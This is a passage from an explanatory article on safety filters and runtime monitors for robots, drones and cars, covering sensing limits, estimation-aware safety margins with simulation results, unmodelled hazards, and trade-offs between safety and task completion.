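Wan and colleagues describe three options for when the robot cannot tell the states apart. Designers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by keeping full bottles away from the robot. The robot can choose an action that is safe in both states, such as pouring over a bowl. Or it can switch to the backup and put the bottle down.

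More measurements help only if they measure what the safety limit depends on. Suppose a drone must stay on one side of a diagonal fence but can measure only its east–west position. However precise that measurement is, it cannot determine which side of the fence the drone is on. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), a companion paper, proves that if a limit depends even partly on something the sensors cannot measure, no number of measurements can certify that an action stays within it.

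### What a safety margin costs

The usual way to handle imperfect sensing is to add a margin. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) simulated a drone flying past an obstacle with noisy position estimates and the worst permitted wind. They ran 2,000 flights with each filter.

| Filter | Flights with a collision | Distance from the obstacle's centre at first intervention |
|---|---|---|
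| None | 100% | – |
| Treats the estimate as exact | 70.8% | 0.78 m |
| Fixed margin for typical uncertainty | 0.2% | 1.29 m |
| Fixed margin for the greatest uncertainty | 0% | 1.63 m |
| Margin that follows the uncertainty | 0% | 1.41 m |

The last filter predicts how the uncertainty will change and assumes that new measurements will shift the estimate in the most harmful way. When it first intervened, the region it treated as unsafe was on average 3.65 times as large as that of the filter with no margin. But its total correction during a flight was smaller than that of any other filter. A larger unsafe region can therefore reduce total interference if it makes the filter act earlier and more gently.

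Paudel and Borquez guarantee at least a 98.9 per cent probability that the drone is clear of the obstacle at any given moment, but they don't guarantee that probability for a whole flight. If the errors at 100 moments were independent, a drone with a 98.9 per cent chance of being clear at each moment would have only a 33 per cent chance of being clear at all of them. The drone stayed clear far more often than that in the flights, but the evidence for whole flights is statistical and comes from simulation. The guarantee also holds only if the estimator's uncertainty estimates are correct.

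*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) notes that a valid barrier function with a margin for estimation error becomes harder to find as the errors grow, and may not exist. *GUARDIAN* (2026) adjusts how conservative its filter is based on how far a small, hostile change in the sensor data could shift the estimated state. In its tests, GUARDIAN kept every simulated run safe, while a standard filter did not ensure safety.

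Engineers can also reduce the need for caution by preserving more of the information relevant to safety. Many learned filters compress camera images into a short list of numbers, which may leave out some of that information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters that miss the same share of hazards. The filter that kept the safety information when compressing images rejected about half as many safe actions as the others.

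### Harm that the requirement leaves out

A margin protects only against specified hazards. Wang and colleagues point out that a requirement covering only collisions may leave out excessive force, spills, dropped objects and getting too close to people.

Designers can often account for a hazard that the state leaves out by adding a variable. For example, if the monitor keeps a running total of a worker's noise exposure, a limit on that total becomes an ordinary state boundary. But each new variable makes the safe set harder to calculate.

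Other harms are hard to express as a boundary. A care robot might follow someone from room to room within every speed and distance limit and still frighten them. Whether it frightens them depends on the person, and perhaps on what happened the day before.

One approach is to learn the boundary from examples. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a monitor and a recovery policy from camera images for hazards that are hard to write as formulas. *AnySafe* lets a user specify a new hazard during operation by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. But someone still has to think of the hazard, and safety then depends on a learned model recognising it. The proof can show that the machine avoids whatever the model labels as dangerous, but it can't show that the labels are right.

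### What other people and machines might do

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how other people behave. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes two seconds to stop, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time. A monitor that allowed for any movement at walking speed would have to slow the car whenever someone ahead was within 3 metres of its path, which in a city is most of the time. If the designers assume that people will stay on the pavement, the car can drive normally, but the guarantee no longer holds if someone steps out.

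Paudel and Borquez tested a worst-case assumption in a simulated pursuit. The pursuing vehicle always steered towards a collision but could not turn faster than a set rate. Their filter cut the collision rate from 25–31 per cent of runs to 0.1–2.5 per cent, depending on the initial uncertainty, but it intervened in 91–100 per cent of runs. They deliberately made the sensor noise large, so the filter would probably intervene less often with ordinary sensors. The guarantee would not cover a pursuer that turned faster than the assumed rate.

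### Safe but unable to finish

Many machines can meet their safety requirement by standing still, even if that means failing their task. In Wan and colleagues' theory, the primary controller affects how often the backup takes over and whether the task succeeds, but not the bound on safety violations.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish safety (freedom from harm) from reliability (the ability to perform consistently). A delivery drone that lands at every false alarm may be very safe but still very unreliable. Mission-level monitors can check for some reliability failures, but they need a backup that can still complete the mission.

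Safety can't be separated from completing the task when failing the task is harmful. If a drone is carrying a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest, the patient may die if it lands early. Designers would have to include the delivery deadline in the safety requirement, and landing would count as safe only after the drone had arrived.

Certifying a set of actions helps here because the planner can keep trying until it finds an acceptable action that also advances the task. The extra attempts take computing time.

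### What more monitors can add

Designers can cover more hazards by adding monitors. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design for a drone, with separate checks on its stability, guidance commands, waypoints and assigned tasks. Another monitor can block a backup manoeuvre when it would be harmful, for example when the robot is physically attached to another one.

Each monitor adds overhead and can raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues stress that frequent unnecessary stops do not resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness.

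Adding monitors also cannot overcome ambiguity if they all use the same observations. Under Wan and colleagues' theorem, two programs that watch the opaque bottle through one camera count as a single monitor, so the limit on usefulness applies to both together. Only a layer with other evidence, such as readings from a touch sensor, could raise that limit.
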